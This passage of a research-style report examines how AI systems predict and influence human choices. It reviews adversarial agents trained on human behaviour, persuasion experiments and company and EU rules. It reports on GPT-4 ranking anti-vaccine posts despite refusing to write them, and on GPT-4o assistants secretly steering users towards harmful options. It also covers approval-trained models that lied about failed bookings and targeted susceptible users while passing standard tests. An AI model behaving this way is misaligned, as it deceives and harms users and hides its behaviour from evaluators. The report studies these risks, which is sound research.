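The adversary also worked much better when it was trained on a good model of people. The researchers trained another version on a standard learning formula, in which a player keeps a running value for each option and updates it after every result. When they tested that version on the imitator of people, the imitator chose the target 58% of the time, compared with 76% when the adversary had been trained on the imitator. The better model therefore more than tripled the shift away from an even split. The comparison took place in simulation, but it is direct evidence that predicting choices better makes it easier to influence them.

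This first task is weaker evidence of harm. People would have earned 25 cents whether they always chose the target or always chose the other square. The adversary changed which square they preferred, but that didn't necessarily reduce their earnings.

In the second task, people saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for a common shape but not for a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people made more mistakes, but kept them spread out, probably because a cluster would have made people more careful. Errors rose by 23%. This adversary received no information about the person playing and relied on what the imitator had learned about people in general.

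In each of the trust game's ten rounds, a person started with 20 units and chose how many to send to the adversary. The amount sent was tripled, and the adversary decided how much to return. When people sent little at first, it returned up to 75% to encourage them to send more. Its repayments then fell sharply, and in the last round it returned nothing. Nobody had programmed this strategy into the adversary, which learned it by practicing against the imitator. The imitator had learned from 232 people that generous repayments lead to larger investments.

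Dezfouli and colleagues note that the imitator learns from ordinary play, so its predictions may be poor in the unusual situations the adversary creates. They kept the imitator small partly to reduce this problem. In the first task, the adversary steered the imitator to the target 76% of the time and people 70% of the time. Poor predictions may explain the gap, but so may differences between the groups of participants.

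Anyone who searched for the best way to influence a simulated person would face the same problem, because the search may find a flaw in the simulation instead of a weakness in people. For example, an adversary trained against the GPT-4.1 digital twins described earlier would have learned to use a default for organ donation, which had a large effect on the twins but no clear effect on the people they represented.

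### Ranking posts that discourage vaccination

A language model can also help someone choose among existing messages. The 2026 *Nature* study by Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 (2023) forecast treatment effects in roughly the right order but overestimated their size by about a factor of two. The study also tested whether someone could misuse GPT-4 to identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intentions to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley reports that GPT-4 could help pick out the most effective posts from an existing set, even though a model may refuse to write such posts itself.

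Overestimating effects matters little when the aim is only to find the most effective messages, as in the earlier example of five messages. Even a mediocre ranking can be useful to a propagandist. Suppose 100 posts lower vaccination intentions by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a propagandist wants to promote five of them.

| How the five posts are chosen | Average fall in intentions |
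|---|---|
| At random | 1.0 point |
| By forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 with the true effects | 2.0 points |
| By perfect forecasts | 3.0 points |

Choosing posts using forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 doubles the average harm, although the forecasts account for only a quarter of the variation between posts. The increase depends on how much the posts' effects differ, because even a perfect ranking would barely increase the harm if all the posts had nearly the same effect.

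Refusing to write harmful text does not prevent this, because the text already exists and the model only has to compare posts. Bickley argues that developers may also need safeguards against using models to rank, optimise or target harmful persuasion. These would be harder to design than a refusal to write, because a model often could not tell from the request alone whether the purpose was harmful. For example, a health agency would have good reason to ask for the same ranking to decide which rumours to answer first.

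### Assistants with a hidden aim

Unlike the small networks and the ranking test, the experiment in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) involved conversations. In it, 233 people discussed hypothetical decisions with assistants based on GPT-4o (2024). Some made financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and others made emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one option the researchers considered best and three they considered harmful. In the financial problems, the harmful options were a product that probably did not exist, one that exceeded the budget, and one with a low initial price but continuing fees.

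Participants rated all four options, talked with an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. One assistant was supposed to help participants. Another secretly aimed to steer them towards a particular harmful option. A third had the same aim and a list of established manipulation tactics, such as flattery, guilt and false urgency. The table shows how often participants' top choice changed for the worse or for the better.

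| Change after the conversation | Neutral assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The figures for harmful changes in financial decisions come from the paper's results section. The abstract instead gives 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden aim. Depending on which figures are right, the manipulative assistants increased harmful changes by 24 to 33 percentage points. For emotional decisions, the figures are the same in both sections, and the increase was about 29 points.

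The list of tactics made no clear difference to these choices, but it did affect people's ratings. Compared with the neutral assistant, the assistant with the tactics lowered ratings of the best option by 0.84 standard deviations in the financial problems, and the one with only the hidden aim lowered them by 0.59. In the emotional problems, the drops were 0.54 with the tactics and 0.66 without them. GPT-4o may already have learned most of the tactics from its training text. If so, anyone who gave it a harmful aim would get much of the effect without knowing any psychology.

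Most participants did not seem to notice the manipulation. In the financial problems, 87% of those who talked to the assistant with only a hidden aim described it as helpful, and 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when asked for their general impressions. With the added tactics, 29% mentioned such signs, so the tactics seem to have made the manipulation easier to notice in these problems. The 13% and 29% figures probably underestimate suspicion, because the researchers did not ask about it directly. The tactics also moved people's ratings further, but did not lead more people to switch to a harmful option.

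The measure of harm is rather broad, because it counts changes from one bad option to another as well as changes from the best option to a bad one. Someone who switched from the product with continuing fees to the one over budget might not have been any worse off. This may partly explain why the neutral assistant had so many harmful changes. Changes to the best option don't have this problem, and they also fell by a large amount.

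Participants had little reason to resist, because they were choosing unbranded products for an imaginary user, with no money at stake, and the assistant was their only source of advice. A real customer can read reviews, ask a friend or put off the purchase. The figures are good evidence that GPT-4o could change stated preferences in these conditions, but a poor estimate of how often it could make people buy the wrong product.

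The experiment also doesn't isolate how much prediction contributed. The manipulative assistants had to reason about each user's beliefs and emotions, but Sabour and colleagues did not measure whether that reasoning was correct. All three assistants, including the neutral one, had the participant's personality scores, so the comparison cannot show what the scores added. An assistant that confidently recommended the bad option might have done nearly as well. The experiment does show how much an adviser can achieve by controlling the information and using feedback from the user's replies, whether or not it predicts well.

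### Training a model for users' approval

In Sabour's experiment, the researchers gave the assistant its harmful aim. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether manipulation could also arise without anyone asking for it. The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024) to get approval, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users. In each round, they collected approved and disapproved conversations between the model and the users, then trained the model further to make answers like the approved ones more likely.

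Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the booking tool failed when the model tried to book tickets. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see it themselves, so the model learned to report a successful booking. In another setting, simulated users wanted encouragement for harmful habits, and the model learned to provide it.

Not all real users would approve of such encouragement, so the researchers also divided the simulated users into a susceptible group and a majority who rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the others appropriate advice.

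Simple arithmetic explains why so small a minority can matter. Suppose susceptible users approve only of harmful answers, and everyone else approves only of sound ones:

| What the model does | Users who approve |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone harmful answers | 2% |
| Gives everyone sound answers | 98% |
| Gives harmful answers only to susceptible users | 100% |

Training for the highest approval will keep pushing the model towards the last row if it can tell the groups apart. To do that, it must predict fairly precisely which individuals are susceptible. Suppose a clue in the conversation, such as a mention of loneliness, appears for 90% of susceptible users and 5% of the others. Among 1,000 users, that is 18 susceptible people and 49 others. Giving harmful answers to all 67 would lose more approval than it gained, so training would not favour it. Harmful answers would increase approval overall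 only if the clue appeared for fewer than about 1.8% of the others.

The simulated users were probably easier to tell apart than real ones. Their background descriptions implied that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Williams and colleagues report that the result also held when they did not tell the model that these users were gullible. But they did not test it on real people, whose susceptibility may vary with the topic or the day. The main experiments also used small language models to determine what users would approve of. Because simulated people often differ from real ones, the study is better evidence of what approval training can produce than of how often it would happen.

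Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often reduced the harm. In the booking task, however, the trained model stopped lying about successful bookings but deceived users in a different way. It tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

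Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the change. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original. This is expected because a general test may never include the clues that trigger the harmful answers. To find such behaviour, an evaluator would have to compare the answers the model gives to people who are more and less easily influenced.

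### When trial and error can replace a forecast

Williams and colleagues' model produced different answers, and training reinforced the ones that worked. The researchers did not give it a theory of human weakness or reward it for predicting what users would do. It learned from the feedback to associate certain users with certain reactions, which is a form of prediction. With plentiful feedback, a model can therefore learn to influence people without first being able to forecast their behavior accurately.

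The earlier example of 20 messages shows how large the difference can be. The messages' effects averaged 3 points with a standard deviation of 1, and ratings had a standard deviation of 25. Suppose a platform shows each message to 5,000 users and records their ratings. Chance then adds an error of about 0.35 points to each message's average, so the measured and true effects correlate at about 0.94.

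| How the message is chosen | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| At random | 3.0 points |
| By forecasts with a correlation of 0.45 | 3.8 points |
| By testing each message on 5,000 people | 4.8 points |
| With perfect knowledge | 4.9 points |

The platform can get almost all of the possible benefit by running the test, without a model of human choice. Better forecasts would mainly let it skip the test. They would help far more when someone cannot experiment, such as a negotiator with one chance to make an offer, a small campaign with few supporters to test messages on, or a propagandist who wants to avoid attention. A platform with thousands of possible messages could also use forecasts to choose which ones to test.

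Forecasts can also be combined with feedback, as in the task with two squares. The adversary used a model of people in general but adjusted to each player's choices. A language model in a long conversation is in a similar position because each of the user's replies gives it more evidence about them. The experiments described here do not show how much this adds to its persuasiveness.

Steering people's decisions is harder without control over their situation than without accurate forecasts. The adversary decided every payout, and the simulated users in the booking task could not check whether they had a ticket. Outside the laboratory, other sellers can make a better offer, journalists can expose a lie, and people who feel cheated can leave. Even a perfect forecast of how someone would respond to a message is useless if the persuader cannot get them to read the message. An assistant that someone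 consults about most purchases would have much more control than a single advertiser, even if its forecasts were no better.

### Using the same forecasts to help people

Forecasts of people's choices can be used for different goals. Dezfouli and colleagues used the same imitator of people to train another adversary for the trust game, this time to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. For example, if a person sent 10 of their 20 units, the adversary tended to return about 30% of the tripled amount, which left each player with about 20. Among the 155 people who played against it, the gap in earnings was significantly smaller than with random repayments or with the selfish adversary.

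This version also steered people. Early in the game, it made large repayments to encourage them to invest, because it could not equalise earnings if they sent fewer than 5 units. Most players would probably have approved of the aim, but they did not choose it, and the method was as hidden from them as the selfish version's.

Forecasts can also protect people from their own mistakes without hidden steering. The imitator in the key-pressing task predicted when people would make errors. An employer whose staff watch for rare faults on a production line could use similar predictions to schedule breaks before attention drops. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that their framework could help detect and avoid flawed choices.

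Rankings of harmful posts can also help people who want to limit the harm. In the earlier example with 100 posts, a health agency with time to answer only five could use forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 to choose them. If all the posts had equally large audiences, those five would account for about 10% of the total harm, compared with 5% for five chosen at random. The forecasts double the results for both the propagandist and the agency, but the propagandist needs only a few effective posts. The agency still has to deal with the other 90% of the harm, and answering a post may not undo its effect. The agency would gain most by using the forecasts before the worst posts had spread.

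## How persuasive AI is and how much knowing the person adds

Conversations with language models can shift people's opinions, donations and purchases, sometimes by a lot. Experiments so far suggest that most of this effect doesn't come from working out what will persuade each individual, so better predictions of individuals may not make the models much more persuasive.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

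*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports experiments in which 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Each person rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The average version of the chatbot moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The table shows how much each change to the chatbot added.

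| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.5 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 (GPT-4o) to 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
| System that picks the most promising reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| Prompt to supply facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

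The models in the last row had the person's initial rating and written reasons for it. In later experiments they also had nine other details, such as age, party and trust in AI. The researchers tried putting this information in the prompt, fine-tuning on it, and using it to pick replies. The average gain was 0.43 points, with a margin of error of about 0.2, and no method gained more than 1 point.

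To choose replies, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to move opinion most. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with GPT-4o from August 2024. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar. Predicting how people in general will respond therefore helps a persuader, as it helped the adversaries trained on human choices, but adding details about the individual helped much less.

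Using facts and information persuaded people most, but many of the claims were wrong. When GPT-4o (March 2025) was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, opinions moved by 15.9 points and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate. The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims. Telling Llama-3.1-405B to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

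### GPT-4 in debates

An earlier experiment seemed to show that personal details matter a great deal. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person online. Half the opponents could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The researchers compared each kind of opponent with a human opponent who could not see these details.

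| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Person with details | −16% | No |
| GPT-4 without details | +22% | No |
| GPT-4 with details | +81% | Yes |

An 81% increase in the odds means that GPT-4 with details was the more persuasive opponent 64% of the time, leaving out ties (1.81 / 2.81). But this comparison changes both the opponent and whether it had the details. Isolating the effect of the details requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them.

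The original paper reported that this difference was significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) withdrew that result because of a calculation error. The details raised the odds by 49%, with a 95% interval from −3% to +128%. This means GPT-4 with the details would beat GPT-4 without them in about 60% of debates, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 69%. A small effect like the one Hackenburg and colleagues found would fit within that range.

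The two results may therefore not conflict. With 150 debates for each kind of opponent, Salvi's experiment could reliably detect only a large effect. If personal details did help more in the debates, the format could explain it. GPT-4 was limited to one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose its argument carefully. Participants also defended a randomly assigned side, and information about their politics might have helped GPT-4 guess what they really thought.

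Both experiments probably understate the value of knowing the person, because even a model given no information beforehand could read the person's messages. Someone who writes that a tax would hurt their small business reveals more than their age and education would. The 0.43 points measure how much information supplied beforehand adds to what the model can learn during the conversation.

### Many arguments instead of the right one

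A persuader who can make dozens of arguments has less need to know which one will work. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders in text conversations. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations.

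The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a person, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's 4.1-point lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared.

In short replies, the AI's estimated lead was zero, give or take 1.7 points. Picking the right argument matters most when replies are short, so the AI should have kept some of its lead if it had been winning because it understood each listener better. This evidence is indirect, since the AI could have been better at choosing arguments and worse at something else. It is also unclear why more claims persuade better. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that this listener finds convincing,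 so that the AI doesn't have to predict which one it is.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) addresses the same question more directly. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else knows and wants. In one experiment, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 (2025) and human persuaders tried to get people to choose a policy, sometimes knowing the listener's values and sometimes not. The paper concludes that models can persuade without planning around what the listener knows and wants, but the experiment with human listeners had only 78 usable conversations with o3.

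### Tailored messages and hidden sensors

A short message can't include dozens of claims or adapt to replies, so personal details should matter more than in a conversation, but the results are mixed. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that ChatGPT's messages had more influence when they matched the reader's psychological profile. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts found that GPT-4's tailored political messages did no better than its best general one. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they expect tailoring to show an advantage with later models or other methods. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear benefit from tailoring.

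Results may differ partly because researchers compare tailored messages with different alternatives. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested charity appeals written by GPT-4.5 (2025) and by people. Some appeals were tailored to the participant's age, sex, politics and religiosity, some were general, and some were tailored to a very different person. Participants divided a 10-cent bonus between themselves and six charities.

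In the first study, tailored appeals raised no more money than general ones, but mismatched appeals raised less. Comparing only tailored with mismatched appeals would have made tailoring look effective, when in fact a bad match had lowered donations. In the second study, people gave 13.7% of their bonus after tailored appeals and 11.1% after general ones, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. The second study used new human-written appeals but the same GPT-4.5 appeals as the first, so better tailoring by the model can't explain the change in results.

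Demographics may be the wrong information to give a model. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested signals that people do not choose to share. Twenty-four people argued with GPT-4 Turbo while wearing a headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size, and at first they did not know that the chatbot could receive the readings. They moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations when it received the readings and in 12 of 46 when it did not.

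This is a large difference, but the readings may not have caused it. Whenever the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo the readings, they also told it to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. Its replies then contained fewer questions, and a more assertive tone could have been persuasive by itself. Giving the chatbot a stranger's heart rate with the same instructions would test whether the person's own readings made the difference.

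### Petitions, donations, purchases and votes

Most of this research measures effects on opinions, which don't seem to predict effects on actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations with models including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 could get people to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across versions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other, neither reliably different from zero.

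Supplying facts was the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures (16.2 points). The best strategy for getting signatures (23.7 points) let the model combine techniques as the conversation went on. It did only 2.5 points better than the best single technique, which is a rough estimate of how much this flexibility added. Because effects on opinions and actions are unrelated, the small benefit of personal details for changing opinions may not carry over to actions. Effects on signing were concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A campaign might therefore gain more by predicting who agrees but hasn't acted than by predicting which argument each person prefers.

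AI can also raise donations substantially. In the contest with human experts, people who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did, while those who talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The AI's effect on opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

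For purchases, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book through a search page or a chatbot. A fifth of the books, picked at random, were secretly sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22% of the time with the search page and 61% of the time with a chatbot told to promote those books. The five models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were about equally persuasive.

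The sponsored books were chosen at random, so the chatbots achieved this without matching the product to the reader. They did present the books as personal matches, and conversations with more of this were more likely to end in a sponsored choice. Two ways of making the other books less appealing, warning about them and describing them flatly, were more strongly associated with sponsored choices. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so these associations don't establish what caused the sales. An advertiser who could also choose which book to promote to each reader might do better.

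Outside a survey, the main difficulty in AI persuasion is getting the conversation to happen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 voters to use a chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. After four weeks of ordinary use, some voters' chatbots began to argue against the voter's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

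| Treatment | Change in opinion (standard deviations) | Change in a hypothetical vote |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of occasional hidden arguments | 0.034 | 1 point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 points |

Four in ten people in the hidden-argument group never encountered an argument, although the researchers had changed the platform to create more openings for one. Those who did encounter one shifted by only about 0.07 standard deviations. The hidden arguments were brief, and weeks of familiarity with the chatbot did not make up for that. People in this group also became less willing to keep using the chatbot. The researchers derived the vote by reinterpreting a survey question, so it does not show how anyone would vote in an election.

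### Reasons and weaknesses

Rational persuasion gives people relevant reasons that they are free to check and reject. Manipulation exploits a weakness, such as a bias or misplaced trust, or hides something that would change people's minds. An organiser who uses the two-stage wording to sell the $30 gamble is manipulating people, because the wording gives them no new reason to prefer it. Forecasts of irrational choices are mainly useful for manipulation.

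Most of the experiments measure how far people moved and do not separate the effect of reasons from the effect of weaknesses in people's judgment. The link between persuasion and the number of claims is weak evidence that people were responding to reasons, because they seem to have had trouble telling true claims from false ones. In the contest with experts, the share of false claims in a conversation had a correlation of 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. People may have weighed the claims honestly without being able to check them, or they may have assumed that any case with so many points must be strong, which would itself be a weakness in judgment.

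The book experiment comes closer to measuring manipulation because the chatbot hid its purpose. One way to test for manipulation is to reveal the hidden fact and see who changes their mind. Before learning about the sponsorship, 30% to 39% of people kept their book when offered a dollar instead. Afterwards, that share fell by about 5 percentage points among people a chatbot had tried to persuade, which means roughly one in seven of the people who had kept their book switched to the dollar. In the search group, the share fell by 1 point.

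Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro take the small drop as a sign of genuine conviction. But most people had already preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so few can have cared much about the choice. The test would be more informative if people minded making the wrong purchase.

None of these experiments identified a particular person's bias in advance and then measured the effect of exploiting it. The heart-rate study comes closest, but it did not test whether the model inferred anyone's state correctly.

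### What better predictions could add

A rough calculation can put limits on the benefit of knowing the individual. Suppose a persuader can use one of eight arguments on each person. The arguments work equally well on average, but each person responds better to some than to others. Let s be the standard deviation of these personal differences, in points, and let R² be the share of their variance that a model can predict. Using the argument with the highest forecast for each person adds, on average:

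gain = 1.42 × √R² × s

The highest of eight random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. The spread s is an assumption, so the table gives three values.

| Spread between people (s) | Model predicts 4% | Model predicts 25% | Model predicts 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 5 points | 1.4 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| 10 points | 2.8 | 7.1 | 14.2 |

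Digital twins accounted for about 4% of the differences between people's answers. Predicting how people differ in their response to an argument is probably harder.

We can estimate the gain from better prediction by scaling up the measured gain of 0.43 points, without knowing s or the number of arguments. The gain grows with the square root of the share of the differences predicted. If the 0.43 points came from predicting 4% of them, predicting 25% would add about 1.1 points and perfect prediction about 2.2, which is roughly what a prompt to supply facts adds. If the models predicted only 1%, the figures would be 2.2 and 4.3 points, because the models would have more room to improve.

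These estimates assume that:

- personal differences follow a bell curve and are unrelated from one argument to the next
- the persuader uses one argument per person and always follows the forecast
- the model in the experiment used its information in this way
- people respond as they do in a paid survey about politics.

A chatbot that makes many arguments at once would gain less from choosing among them. The bell curve could also be badly wrong in the other direction if a few people have a severe weakness. Suppose a model could find the 2% of people whom one appeal would move by an extra 40 points. The average would rise by only 0.8 points, so an experiment that reports averages would show a small benefit from personalisation while those few people suffered serious harm. The chatbot that learned to give harmful encouragement only to susceptible users is an example.

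### Company thresholds and the EU rule

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on which dangerous abilities to test for. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts" (quoted in Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). In March 2026 the company still described the threshold as exploratory. Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, lists it among the misuse risks. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, the framework relies on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

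Google DeepMind (2026) describes randomised experiments with people. Researchers record each participant's attitude, assign them to a group without AI or to one of two forms of AI steering, and then measure their attitude again along with their behaviour. The tests cover how well the manipulation works (efficacy) and how readily the model engages in it (propensity).

OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk when it updated its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. It planned to handle persuasion instead through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

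Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5 also bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, under a similar condition about harm. Both bans have applied since February 2025.

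The clause on vulnerabilities covers the weaknesses of recognised groups. A bias that a model detects in one otherwise ordinary customer would fit better under the clause on manipulative techniques, which would require proof of the distortion and the harm. A chatbot that steers people towards a slightly worse e-book would probably not cause enough harm to violate either clause.

None of the three studies measures how well a model predicts individuals. Google DeepMind's tests come closest because they record each person's attitude before and after the conversation. Researchers could test prediction there by having the model forecast each person's final answer, with and without personal details.
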